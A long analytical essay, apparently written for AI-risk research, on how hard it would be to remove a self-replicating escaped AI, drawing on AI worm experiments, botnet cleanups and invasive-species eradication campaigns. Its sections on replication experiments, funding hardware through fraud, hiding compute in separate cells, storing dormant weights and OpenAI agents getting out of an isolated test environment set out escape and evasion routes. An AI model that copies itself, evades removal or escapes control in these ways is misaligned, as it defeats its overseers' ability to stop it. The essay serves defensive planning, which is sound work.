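A replicator that could run on household electronics would avoid most of these difficulties. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) tested parts of this idea for Anthropic. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Ordinary malware usually works only on the systems its author prepared it for, whereas an AI might work out how to use an unfamiliar device.

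They also bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 between them. No box could hold the whole model, but each ran a piece and passed its result to the next. Together they produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, writing 5,000 tokens takes about three and a half hours, which is consistent with Zhou and Freeman's expectation that such a replicator would take days to double in number.

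In the third experiment, an AI worm started on one of eight cloud machines set up to imitate Android devices. It had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and get a model working on each. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. When earlier copies left them notes, their success rate at the set-up task rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones.

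The announcement drew immediate criticism. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". According to Nolan, Kurtzer's main reasons were that Anthropic's own testing software had launched the AI programs, the prompts told them to spread, and the target machines required no password. Zhou and Freeman had acknowledged the last point and called their result an upper bound on success in the real world. They also wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

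The instruction to spread is the least important of these objections for removal, because a person could release a worm with the same instruction. The missing passwords matter more because they made every machine a possible host, so four successes in five trials don't show how many real TV boxes a model could enter.

The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that GLM-5.2 directed the copying from a separate server because the imitation devices were too small to run it. This limitation affects removal more than the others, because switching off that server would have stopped the spread. Zhou and Freeman warn that a replicator on household devices would have no central point to shut off, but the system they tested had one, like a botnet's command server. The models that came closer to fitting on the devices could not do the copying.

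The model in the Palisade result, which has 27 billion parameters, did copy itself from start to finish, but it ran on GPU servers, for which standard software exists, and it had the address of its next target. Getting a model to run on a cheap device with little memory is harder.

Splitting a model between devices also makes each copy fragile. If one of the 15 boxes goes offline, the other 14 cannot run the model without its piece. Suppose defenders clean a random 5 percent of the boxes each day. The chance that all 15 boxes of a copy survive the day is 0.95^15, or about 46 percent, so more than half of the copies stop. A population that doubles every three days shrinks if defenders stop 20.6 percent of copies a day, and they could do that by cleaning only a little over 1.5 percent of the boxes. This assumes that a broken copy cannot repair itself. A well-designed replicator would keep spare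 boxes that hold the same pieces, but it would then need to capture more boxes for every copy.

The need to split a model becomes less of a protection as smaller models improve. Zhou and Freeman give a rough estimate that a small model will match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. If both comparisons hold, an ability takes less than a year to pass from a leading closed model to a small one that anyone can download. However, the two comparisons use different tests, and skill at hacking is only part of what a replicator needs.

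### Paying for hardware

An AI that cannot find enough machines to break into could rent or buy them. Before any model could complete the copying, METR (2024), a research group that tests advanced models, considered a scenario in which AI agents earn money from crime such as e-mail fraud and spend it on GPUs. METR found no decisive barrier to a population large enough to do the work of thousands or even millions of people. It also thought competent agents could probably hide most of their hardware by dividing it into many small clusters. Its researchers disagreed about how much the threat mattered.

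Renting hardware for a small model is affordable. At Air and colleagues' prices, the single GPU that ran the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model costs $24 to $48 a day. A 5-trillion-parameter model would need at least 32 of the more powerful GPUs, at roughly $1,900 to $3,100 a day, and a thousand copies would cost $2 million or more a day. That much money would be hard to steal without attracting attention or to spend without many fake customers.

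Some AI safety researchers think payment is therefore the easiest place to stop a rogue population. They accept that governments can't prevent all online fraud, but expect that governments can control who buys computing power. A seller can check a customer's identity, and there are far fewer sellers of GPUs than possible victims of fraud. The researchers also point out that a population becomes easier to detect as it does more work.

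Others doubt that anyone could close off the supply. Customers have rented powerful GPU servers with hardly any identity check. Agents might recruit people to buy gaming GPUs in shops, or set up sham start-ups to order larger ones. They could put the machines in ordinary offices and run them as hundreds of separate cells, so finding one would not lead investigators to the rest. Strict rules in one group of countries might also send the business elsewhere.

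The doubters agree with the other side that governments could keep rogue AI away from most of the world's GPUs and that its position would probably get worse over time. But they think some cells would survive even a determined campaign. If they are right, payment controls could suppress rogue AI without eradicating it.

A copy on a rented server stops when the payments stop, so defenders can remove copies that nobody has located by blocking the money. This does not affect stolen machines or machines that the agents' helpers have already bought, so an AI under pressure would have reason to move to those.

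### A frontier model and a small model

The hardware argument mostly holds for a model of 5 trillion parameters. One running copy needs at least four servers with eight data-centre GPUs each, and the GPUs alone draw more than 20 kilowatts. Few places can supply that much power without somebody noticing the load or charging for it. Hosting companies could look for copies by checking customers and their patterns of use, which is much less work than inspecting every computer in the world. In countries whose authorities cooperate, removing all the running copies looks easier than removing an ordinary worm.

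Such a model would run poorly if it tried to avoid data centres by spreading itself over gaming computers. It would need at least 79 GPUs with 32 gigabytes each, and every token would have to pass through all of them in turn. With a delay of 20 milliseconds between machines, each token would take at least 1.6 seconds. If each machine had a 1 percent chance of going offline on a given day, all of them would stay online on only about 45 percent of days. Spare machines would help, but they would make the group even larger and more visible.

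The argument that large models are easier to remove has two gaps. First, the hardware requirement applies only to running copies. A stored copy of 2.5 terabytes fits on one ordinary hard disk, which can sit unpowered in a drawer. Second, a large model does not have to copy itself. In the Palisade tests Claude installed a Qwen model, and an escaped frontier model could likewise leave smaller models behind to carry on its work. Clearing the data centres would then remove the most capable models but leave the ones that are hardest to find.

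A model of about 26 billion parameters already needs too little hardware for that need to make it much easier to remove. Its file is about as large as many video games and takes an evening to send over a home connection. Gaming computers, workstations and even discarded servers can run it, and their owners often have no security staff. Removing it would be much like removing ordinary malware, but harder because the program might find its own way into machines its author never planned for.

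Defenders would still have more time than they have against a fast worm, because a small model runs slowly on cheap hardware. Currently, the greater obstacle to a population of small self-copying models is that they make too many mistakes, and developers are working hard to fix that for commercial reasons.

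## How the size of an invasion at discovery decides the outcome

A small self-copying model might be easy to remove from five gaming computers and impossible to remove from a million. The best evidence on how much the size at discovery matters comes from invasive species, because governments and conservation groups have tried to eradicate weeds, insects and mammals thousands of times and have often recorded how far the invader had spread.

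### What the campaign records show

In a chapter of Veitch and Clout's *Turning the Tide* (2002), Rejmánek and Pitcairn looked at 53 weed infestations that California's agriculture department tried to eradicate between 1972 and 2000. An infestation counted as eradicated when inspectors had found no plants for three years in a row.

| Area over which the weed had spread | Infestations | Eradicated | Average work if eradicated | Average work if still in progress |
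|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 hectares | 15 | 13 (87%) | 63 hours | 174 hours |
| 0.1 to 1 hectare | 7 | 3 (43%) | 180 hours | 277 hours |
| 1 to 100 hectares | 14 | 5 (36%) | 1,496 hours | 1,577 hours |
| 100 to 1,000 hectares | 13 | 3 (23%) | 1,845 hours | 17,194 hours |
| Over 1,000 hectares | 4 | 0 | none eradicated | 42,751 hours |

At the department's cost of about $96 an hour, eradicating one of the smallest patches cost roughly $6,000. The four largest infestations had cost an average of $4 million each, and all four were still there. The table somewhat exaggerates the effect of size, because large campaigns take longer and some of the unfinished ones may have succeeded later. But the three successes above 100 hectares were easier than their size suggests, because the plants were scattered and crews had to treat less than one hectare in each case.

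Pluess, Cannon and colleagues (2012), in *When are eradication campaigns successful?*, collected 136 campaigns against invertebrates, weeds and plant diseases, of which 49 percent succeeded. They tested whether success depended on how fast the authorities reacted, how far the pest had spread, how well prepared the authorities were, and whether the campaign took place on an island. Of these factors, only the spread of the pest predicted the outcome.

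The same group then looked for thresholds in data from 173 campaigns. *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns* (Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues, 2012) found that 67 percent succeeded when the infested area was below 4,905 hectares and 33 percent when it was above. The exact threshold probably means little outside this dataset. Speed mattered in this analysis, unlike in the earlier one, as 47 percent of campaigns above the threshold succeeded if they began within 11 months of somebody noticing the problem, and 15 percent if they began later.

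Size had a weaker effect on campaigns against insects and their relatives. *Determinants of successful arthropod eradication programs* (Tobin, Kean and colleagues, 2013) covers 672 campaigns, of which 395 succeeded, 110 failed and 167 were unfinished or had no known outcome. A tenfold increase in area divided the odds of success by 1.3, which would lower an 80 percent chance to about 75 percent. Being easy to detect multiplied the odds by about eight. Campaigns did well against species that scientists could lure into traps with a specific scent, and worst against insects that live inside wood. A large population that is easy to detect may therefore be easier to eradicate than a small one that is hard to find.

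Eradication has had its highest success rate on islands. Spatz, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication*, counted 1,550 attempts to remove mammals, birds and other vertebrates from 998 islands. Of the completed attempts, 88 percent succeeded. That figure leaves out 167 cases in which the animals were eradicated but later came back. Counting those as failures lowers the rate to 78 percent.

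These rates don't measure the chance of eradicating an invasion picked at random, because every dataset here contains only invasions that somebody tried to eradicate, and authorities seldom begin a campaign that looks hopeless. Failures also get written up less often, as Tobin and colleagues and Spatz and colleagues both acknowledge. The rates can also change a lot depending on how unfinished campaigns are counted. The insect programmes have a success rate of 78 percent if the 167 unfinished campaigns are excluded, and 59 percent if they are all counted as failures. Pluess and colleagues counted unfinished campaigns as failures, so their rates may prove too low.

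People's choice of which invasions to fight probably also hides part of the effect of size. If they take on a large invasion only when it looks unusually easy to remove, the recorded success rate for large invasions will be higher than it would be for typical ones.

### One seaweed on two coasts

The tropical alga *Caulerpa taxifolia* provides a nearly controlled comparison, because the same strain invaded two coasts. *Doughnuts with the Prince* (Sugden, 2000) describes the first invasion. In 1984 somebody noticed a patch about a metre square on the seabed below the Oceanographic Museum in Monaco, which kept the alga in its aquariums. Nobody removed it. Five years later it covered a hectare, having doubled about every four and a half months. In 1990 it turned up 5 kilometres to the east and 150 kilometres to the west. The first scientific report, *Introduction of the tropical alga Caulerpa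 taxifolia* (Meinesz and Hesse, 1991), appeared seven years after the escape. By the end of 2000 the alga had colonised about 131 square kilometres of seabed in six countries, and eradication was no longer realistic.

In California, divers surveying eelgrass for a power plant found the alga in Agua Hedionda Lagoon, north of San Diego, on June 12, 2000. They realised it did not belong there and alerted the state. *California's reaction to Caulerpa taxifolia* (Anderson 2005) describes the response. Some scientists doubted that eradication was possible, and some wanted to study how the alga grew first. But an official at the regional water board proposed handling the invasion as an oil spill, which released emergency money, and treatment began 17 days after the discovery. Divers covered each colony with black plastic sheeting, sealed the edges with bags of gravel and put chlorine underneath.

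Woodfield and Merkel (2006), in *Eradication and Surveillance of Caulerpa taxifolia within Agua Hedionda Lagoon, Carlsbad, California*, report that the alga covered 1,047 square metres at discovery and 0.4 square metres in the summer of 2002. Divers last found any that September. Officials announced in *Caulerpa Taxifolia Eradication* (2006) that it was gone from the lagoon and from a second, smaller site. According to SCCAT's *Newport Caulerpa Rapid Response Eradication Plan* (2021), the whole effort took eight years and cost more than $7 million, even though the alga covered less than a football pitch when it was discovered.

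The comparison has flaws. A lagoon is easier to search than an open coast, and California had the Mediterranean invasion as a warning, which had led the US government to list the alga as a noxious weed in 1999. California did not find its invasion especially early, since Woodfield and Merkel think the alga had probably been in the lagoon for at least four years. The clearest difference is that California acted once it found the alga, while nobody removed the patch in Monaco when it was first seen and small enough to cover with a single tarpaulin.

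Washington State caught the northern giant hornet, an Asian species that preys on honeybees, at a similarly early stage. Residents near the Canadian border reported the first ones in December 2019. In October 2020, entomologists trapped live hornets, radio-tagged them and followed one to its nest. The nest held nearly 200 new queens, counting those still developing. Most queens die before starting a colony, but any survivors could have built nests the next spring. The state destroyed three more nests in 2021, bringing the total to four, and found none afterwards. State and federal officials declared the hornet eradicated in December 2024.

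### Why islands succeed

Rats have often lived on an island for a century before anyone tries to remove them, so early discovery cannot explain the success of eradication on islands. The shoreline helps by limiting how large the population can get and keeping more animals from walking in. An island also often has a single owner or government that can approve the whole operation. For most mammals there is a method, usually poison bait or hunting, that puts every animal at risk.

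The eradication method seems to matter at least as much as being surrounded by water. Pluess and colleagues found no advantage for islands in campaigns against weeds and plant pests, and they cite a review of 30 weed projects in the Galápagos, only four of which succeeded. Having a single decision-maker probably helps too. In Spatz and colleagues' data, 82 percent of attempts succeeded on inhabited islands and close to 90 percent on uninhabited ones. Residents have pets, livestock and buildings to protect, and they may object to poison.

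Mainland campaigns can also work. *The large‐scale removal of mammalian invasive alien species in Northern Europe* judges 12 of 15 large programmes successful. Some of the 12 depend on continued trapping and on buffer zones or fences, so they are eliminations by the definitions used here.

South Georgia, a mountainous British territory in the South Atlantic, was the largest test of the island method. Sealing and whaling ships had brought the rats, which ate the eggs and chicks of ground-nesting birds. The South Georgia Heritage Trust, a Scottish charity, ran the operation.

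Rats lived only on the island's ice-free land, which glaciers cut into separate blocks. Genetic tests indicated that rats rarely, if ever, crossed the ice, so a team could clear one block and leave the next for another year. The glaciers were retreating, however, and some of the blocks would eventually have joined up. The team treated about 128 square kilometres in 2011 as a trial, and the rest in 2013 and 2015.

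Helicopters then spread cereal pellets containing brodifacoum, a poison that stops blood from clotting. It takes several days to kill, so rats do not connect the illness with the bait or learn to avoid it. The pilots used satellite positioning to fly parallel lines with overlapping strips of bait, because a gap as wide as one rat's home range could leave a survivor. They checked the map of each flight and went back over any gaps. Other workers put bait by hand in the buildings of the old whaling stations. The team worked in late summer and autumn, when natural food was running short and the rats were breeding less.

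The helicopters dropped about 300 tonnes of bait over more than 1,000 square kilometres. The bait went everywhere a rat could live, so the team did not have to find any rats during the baiting and avoided the detection problem that defeats many insect campaigns. The team needed to look for rats only afterwards, to check that the baiting had worked. The Trust declared the island free of rats in 2018, after a survey.

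### Discovery delay for a self-copying AI

If an escaped AI starts as one copy and nothing slows its growth, the number of copies at discovery depends only on how many times the population has doubled, which is the time to discovery divided by the doubling time. Halving the time to discovery therefore reduces the number of copies found exactly as much as making the population take twice as long to double.

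The table again uses a doubling time of three days. The last two columns assume that only a limited number of machines are both vulnerable and able to run the model, and that copies look for new hosts at random. As more of these machines are infected, more attempts to spread reach a machine that already has a copy.

| Discovery after | No limit on hosts | 20,000 possible hosts | 1 million possible hosts |
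|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 10 copies | 10 | 10 |
| 30 days | 1,024 | 974 | 1,023 |
| 60 days | 1,048,576 | 19,626 | about 512,000 |

With 20,000 possible hosts, the population reaches half of them on day 43, and growth slows sharply from about then. With a million, it reaches half on day 60. A shortage of hosts barely helps defenders in the first month, when plenty of machines are still free. It helps a great deal later, but only because the AI has already taken most of the machines it can use. Cleaned machines can also be taken again unless somebody fixes the weakness, much as the surviving goats on Raoul Island had more to eat.

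If an escaped AI were discovered after 10 days, the median for intrusions, there would be about ten copies. That is probably too optimistic, because a company that finds one copy on its server may treat it as an ordinary break-in and never learn about the other nine. The invasion is discovered only when somebody realises that the copies belong to one population.

People can also be slow to act after noticing a problem, as they were in Monaco. At OpenAI, about seven weeks passed between the first sighting of its agents' unauthorised behaviour and the alert that led the company to stop it. In that time, a population that doubled every three days would have grown from one copy to about 80,000.

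Delay adds more to the work of a campaign than to its length. If defenders remove 30 percent of the copies a day, getting below one copy takes about 18 days from a start of ten copies, 55 days from 1,024 and 110 days from a million. But on the first day they remove three copies in the first case and more than 300,000 in the last. Keeping up that percentage at the larger scale would take automated tools and the cooperation of very many owners.

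### What would count as an island

A data centre with no outside connection is the closest equivalent to an island. Its boundary limits the number of hosts, one company can decide to shut everything down, and staff can reach every machine. Wiping and reinstalling all the machines, including those that look clean, would be the equivalent of spreading bait. This is expensive, but it does not depend on a scanner that recognises the AI. The boundary is the weak point. OpenAI intended its test environment to be isolated in this way, but its agents got out.

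A large cloud company might divide its network into blocks and clear them one at a time, as was done on South Georgia. The barriers between blocks would have to be much tighter than the glaciers that separated them on the island. A 372-gigabyte model can cross a fast connection in under an hour, so one forgotten link could let it back into a cleared block. The company would also be wiping machines that its customers were paying to use, so the work would be more like an eradication on an inhabited island.

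Gaming computers in people's homes are more like a continent, because they all connect to the internet, each has its own owner, and nobody has the authority to wipe them all. A campaign there would depend on finding the copies early. In the example above, it would have perhaps a month before there were more than a thousand.

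## Hosts that are never cleaned: unpatched machines and animal reservoirs

Even a campaign that starts early depends on owners to clean their machines, and some never do. To see how much a slow minority matters, suppose a worm has infected 10 million machines and has stopped spreading. The owners of 90 percent of them act quickly, and the number still infected in that group halves every six months. In the other 10 percent, it halves every four years.

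| Years | Quick group | Slow group | Total | Fall over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | |
| 1 | 2,250,000 | 841,000 | 3,091,000 | 69% |
| 2 | 562,500 | 707,000 | 1,270,000 | 59% |
| 4 | 35,000 | 500,000 | 535,000 | 27% |
| 6 | 2,200 | 354,000 | 356,000 | 17% |

The model gives about 356,000 infected machines after six years, compared with about 9,000 if the first year's rate of progress had continued. Nearly all of them are in the slow group, which would take about 80 years to fall below one infected machine. If the quick owners acted twice as fast, the six-year total would fall by only about 2,200, whereas if the slow owners did, it would fall to about 127,000.

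### Conficker after its operators left

Conficker is a good test of how fast owners clean infected machines, because its operators lost control of it early and abandoned it. In 2009 an industry coalition, the Conficker Working Group, took over most of the web addresses that infected machines contacted for instructions. The group redirected those addresses to a sinkhole, a server that defenders use to record which machines connect to it.

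Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, analysed the sinkhole's records from February 2009 to September 2014. The records contain network addresses, and one machine can use many. In Germany a home connection typically got a new address every day, so one infected computer could look like seven in a week. Asghari and colleagues therefore used the average number of addresses seen per hour. This misses machines that are switched off, but it allows a fair comparison of how fast infections fell in different countries.

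Asghari and colleagues compared 62 countries. Infections typically peaked around the end of 2010, probably because the worm had run out of vulnerable machines, and then fell by a fairly constant percentage. The median decline was 37 percent a year, which halves the number of infections in about 18 months. The rate was about 23 percent in the slowest countries and over 50 percent in the fastest. The Working Group had put the worldwide total above five million at the start of 2011. At the median rate, five million infections would fall to about 900,000 by September 2014, and the researchers report that nearly a million machines were still infected.

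A constant rate of decline doesn't fit the two-group model, in which the decline slows over time, possibly because Microsoft's patch was already two years old at the peak. Owners who patch quickly had installed it by then, so the sinkhole may have recorded mostly the slow group. The decline could also slow later, as the countries with the slowest declines make up more of the total. CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete* quotes Asghari as saying that the people still infected "might remain infected forever".

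Conficker took 18 months to shrink by half, and it shrank only because it had few machines left to infect. Cleaning at this pace would not have stopped a worm that was still spreading to new hosts. To keep pace with an escaped AI that doubled every three days, as in the earlier examples, owners would have to clean half the infected machines within three days.

Governments and industry groups in Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands ran national programmes to speed up the cleaning. These typically told internet providers which customers had infected machines and offered help with removing the malware. Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect on how fast Conficker spread, how high it peaked or how fast it declined. The difference in the rate of decline between countries with and without a programme could easily have been chance (p = 0.54).

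With so few programmes to compare, the test could have missed a moderate benefit. Staff at the German centre also said that much of the country's response to Conficker came before the centre opened in 2010. But the providers' experience suggests why the benefit might have been small. Two North American providers said that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others caught the worm again soon after removing it. Some providers may not have passed on the warnings, since a botnet without an operator seemed harmless. Finland, however, has had a notification system since 2005, and its infection rates have been consistently low.

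Software piracy had a much clearer association with infections. Asghari and colleagues compared countries with high and low piracy rates, allowing for differences in technological development. At the peak, the high-piracy countries had 5.5 times as many infections per user of the vulnerable Windows versions. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates because they fear an update will disable the system. That also turns off Microsoft's malware removal tool, which arrives with the updates.

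In many countries Conficker declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, so infected machines seem to have stayed in service longer than other old computers. They were also more likely to have other malware. About 15 percent of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker records. A stricter day-by-day comparison gives 6 percent, still far more than chance would produce, since each botnet had infected only a small percentage of internet subscribers.

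### Machines that owners cannot patch

Some owners know their machines are infected and still don't clean them. *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT* (Carhart and Hoff, 2026) describes what the security firm Dragos finds in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical processes in places such as factories and power stations. It is not unusual to find 10 to 70 different old infections in one facility. Conficker is among the most common and is still spreading.

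A refinery might still run a control system from 2003 on Windows XP. Replacing it can cost millions and requires a long shutdown, and the company that made it may no longer exist. If a patch exists, the equipment maker may have to approve it, and the plant may stop for maintenance only once or twice a year. Turning off the file-sharing features that Conficker and similar worms use can cut operators off from the process they control. Carhart and Hoff warn that a badly planned clean-up can do more damage than the malware. Carhart (2026), in *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026*, adds that some such clean-ups have nearly put companies out of business.

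Cleaning also fails because infections come back from machines that were not on the network during the cleanup. Contractors bring in laptops and USB drives used at other sites. According to Carhart and Hoff, one missed device on a shelf or in a contractor's backpack can force a company to repeat the whole cleanup. Companies sometimes call in Dragos after a second or third attempt has failed. Such infections can also reach machines without internet access, as when USB drives carried one worm to laptops on the International Space Station. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) describes a Conficker infection in 2016 at Gundremmingen, a German nuclear power plant.

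Many of these machines can't reach the internet, so they never report to a sinkhole. The sinkhole count can therefore approach zero while the worm keeps spreading inside isolated networks. CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old* cites research by the security firm Trend Micro that counted more than 2.5 million successful infections in 2017. The number of infected machines may be lower, because an unpatched computer can catch the worm repeatedly. Carhart and Hoff cite 2020 Trend Micro data showing Conficker on hundreds of industrial computers, but the data cover only one company's customers.

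### WannaCry and Slammer

WannaCry appeared in May 2017 and within hours had encrypted files on computers in more than 150 countries, demanding a ransom to unlock them. It exploited a Windows flaw using a method that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked that April. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw about two months before the outbreak, on March 14.

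Sophos' *WannaCry Aftershock* explains that each new copy of the worm first tried to contact a particular web address, a long string of apparently random letters. If it got a response, it stopped. Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security firm Kryptos Logic, noticed the address in the code and found that nobody owned it. He registered it, and only afterwards learned that he had activated a kill switch.

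*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the research group GovAI, describes WannaCry's kill switch as accidental and says it halted the attack after seven hours. The report estimates that WannaCry still caused about $1 billion in damage, and that a worst-case version could have caused on the order of $100 billion. A later variant used a different kill-switch address, which the security firm Check Point registered (*New Kill-Switch, New Sinkhole*).

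WannaCry's kill switch stopped the damage but left the copies in place. A year and a half later, TechSpot's *WannaCry still lies dormant on thousands of computers* reported that hundreds of thousands of computers were still infected. PC Gamer's *WannaCry ransomware could still wreak havoc if there's an internet outage* quotes figures from Kryptos Logic, which saw 220,648 network addresses contact the kill switch in one day and almost 640,000 in one week. Much of the difference is probably due to computers being counted more than once as their addresses changed, as happened with Conficker. If the kill-switch domain had gone offline, these copies could have started encrypting files.

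A copy of WannaCry on an isolated industrial network can't reach the kill switch. Carhart and Hoff report that the worm continues to spread on such networks, although some variants never encrypt anything. In this respect, a plant that followed good practice by disconnecting from the internet may be worse off than one that stayed connected.

WannaCry was still the most common named ransomware family in Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q2 2026. Non-mobile statistics*. It accounted for 7.14 percent of the 71,860 users the company protected from ransomware that quarter, or about 5,100 people. Its share was 8.58 percent in the company's *IT threat evolution in Q3 2024*. These figures cover only attacks that antivirus software detected, so they don't measure how many unprotected machines still carry the worm.

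Slammer, an earlier worm, seems to have almost disappeared. In January 2003 it infected about 75,000 database servers within minutes, and its traffic overloaded networks around the world. Twenty years later, Kristoff reported in *Remembering SQL Slammer* that about 300 widely distributed systems, monitored for several weeks, had received no copies. Simpson (2026) said in *Re: OT: Routers with highest uptime*, a post to a network operators' mailing list, that Slammer traffic is still easy to see, but gave no measurements. Kristoff's test is better evidence, though it could not detect copies inside private networks.

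Slammer was easier to remove than Conficker because it existed only in a server's memory, so a restart erased it. Network operators also blocked the traffic it used to spread, which protected servers whose owners had never installed the patch. Some of those blocks were still in place two decades later. Conficker wrote itself to disk and could travel on USB drives, so neither restarting machines nor blocking traffic would have been enough.

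In 2004, a Windows XP update turned on the built-in firewall by default, another change that did not depend on individual owners. Halstead and Righetti find that individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, and some infected tens of millions of machines. Better security has since made this much harder, and states have carried out the recent major attacks. The main obstacle for amateurs is now finding a flaw in widely used software that lets a worm take control of a machine without the user doing anything.

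AI could remove that obstacle. Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and forecasters to suppose that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop such an attack within three months. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round of the survey. Such an attack would also matter for removal, because a worm or an escaped AI that used a new flaw could infect well-maintained machines as well as neglected ones, at least until a patch arrived.

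### Guinea worm in Chad's dogs

The campaign against Guinea worm found an important reservoir only when it was close to success. People catch this parasite by drinking water that contains tiny crustaceans carrying its larvae. About a year later, a worm up to a metre long emerges through the skin, usually on the leg, and releases new larvae if the person steps into water. There is no vaccine or curative drug, so health workers handed out cloth filters, treated ponds with a chemical that kills the crustaceans, and kept patients out of the water. These measures helped reduce human cases from about 3.5 million a year in the mid-1980s to 15 in 2024.

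Guinea worm reappeared in Chad in 2010, after about ten years without a reported case. Two years later, health workers began to find worms in dogs, and genetic tests showed that they were the same species that infected people. In 2019 Chad reported more than 1,900 infected dogs and fewer than 50 infected people. The disease had seemed to meet the Dahlem condition about animal reservoirs because the campaign had treated humans as the only host that mattered.

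Dogs probably catch the parasite mainly by eating raw fish or fish guts, so filtering people's drinking water does not protect the dogs. Health workers began paying owners to report infected dogs and keep them tied up away from ponds, and asked fishing communities to bury fish waste. Infections among Chad's dogs fell by more than three quarters between 2019 and 2024. A campaign that includes dogs is slower and more expensive than one among people alone, and WHO will not certify a country as free of the disease while its animals still carry it.

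Human cases were a poor guide to the number of worms in dogs, much as sinkhole records are a poor guide to the number of Conficker infections on isolated networks. For an escaped AI, the most misleading figure would probably be the number of copies on machines that report to security companies. The dogs also show that clearing a reservoir can require different methods. Defenders might, for example, have to pay to replace old machines whose owners can't afford to repair them.

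### Whether AI-written patches could shrink the reservoir

In 2026 AI began finding software flaws much faster than people could fix them. Under Project Glasswing, which began in April, Anthropic and its partners use its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Since September, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

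Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, contrasts the 217 fixes after seven months with the thousands of flaws reported. The comparison is partly unfair because Anthropic passes only some of its findings on to maintainers. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the figures also leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and fix in their own software.

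Much of the delay comes from checking possible flaws. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said that people had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000. VulnCheck argues that Anthropic's new scanning service passes this work on to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

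AI could also write the patches, but early results were poor. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. The models rarely closed every route of attack without also changing how the software behaved. Newer models have since replaced both and may do better. Reliability matters because a bad patch can make owners more reluctant to install the next one. Microsoft's early patches for the flaw that Slammer used caused problems on working servers, and the company had to withdraw some of them.

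Microsoft had released a patch before each of these three outbreaks, about one month ahead of Conficker, two months ahead of WannaCry and six months ahead of Slammer. Getting owners to install the patches was harder. An AI can write a patch in minutes, but a refinery that shuts down twice a year will wait three months on average to install it. The median time from the disclosure of a flaw to a public method of attack was 24 days in 2025, according to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*.

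AI would help most where no patch exists, which was true of 26 percent of the advisories in the same report. It might repair software whose maker has gone out of business, or test a patch against a simulated plant so that engineers can approve it sooner. For home computers, Asghari and colleagues recommend turning on automatic updates by default and extending them to unlicensed copies of Windows. AI-written patches sent out this way could shrink the reservoir of unpatched machines without waiting for each owner to act, but they would do little for machines that no longer receive updates.

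Few of the machines that still carry Conficker could run an escaped AI. A typical Windows XP computer can use at most about 4 gigabytes of memory, far too little for the 13-gigabyte model in the earlier examples. It could still store the model's file or relay messages, though. The reservoir for AI will probably grow as today's hardware ages. A gaming computer or factory server bought in 2026 may be able to run a small model. If it stays in use as long as the refinery's control system, it could still be running in the late 2040s, long after everyone has stopped writing patches for it.

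## Dormant copies: seed banks, laboratory stocks and stored model files

An infected computer that nobody cleans still sends traffic that defenders may notice, but a dormant copy produces no activity for them to detect. Biologists mostly study dormancy in seeds, spores and eggs, but Webster and Lennon (2025), in *Dormancy in the origin, evolution and persistence of life on Earth*, define it broadly enough to include things that are not alive. By their criteria, anything can be dormant if it has a more active and a less active state, can move between them, and decays more slowly in the less active one.

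A model's weights meet all three criteria. On a disk they use no power and send no traffic, and they become active when someone loads them onto suitable hardware. Disks eventually fail, but the owner can copy the file to a new disk without losing anything.

### Why removing every active copy is not enough

In the earlier example, removing 30 percent of running copies a day cleared 10,000 of them in about 73 days, but it would have no effect on stored copies. A campaign has to continue until the last dormant copy is no longer viable, or find and destroy the dormant copies separately.

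Seeds, at least, eventually die. If a weed drops 50,000 seeds and half of those remaining sprout or rot each year, it takes 16 years until less than one seed is left. If nine-tenths sprout or rot each year, it takes five. Throughout that time, someone has to kill every seedling before it flowers, because one plant that sets seed restarts the wait.

In *Theoretical assessment of persistence and adaptation in weeds with complex life cycles*, Lauenroth and Gokhale (2023) simulated 30 years of herbicide and ploughing against Johnsongrass, a common farm weed. Most populations without a seed bank (a stock of dormant seeds in the soil) died out in that time, but none of those with one did. A few populations recovered by evolving resistance to the herbicide. Without a seed bank, this happened only in the first nine years, but with one it could happen after the weed had been very rare for many years.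 Adding a second herbicide drove the simulated weed extinct within 15 years, so eradication is still possible when there is a seed bank.

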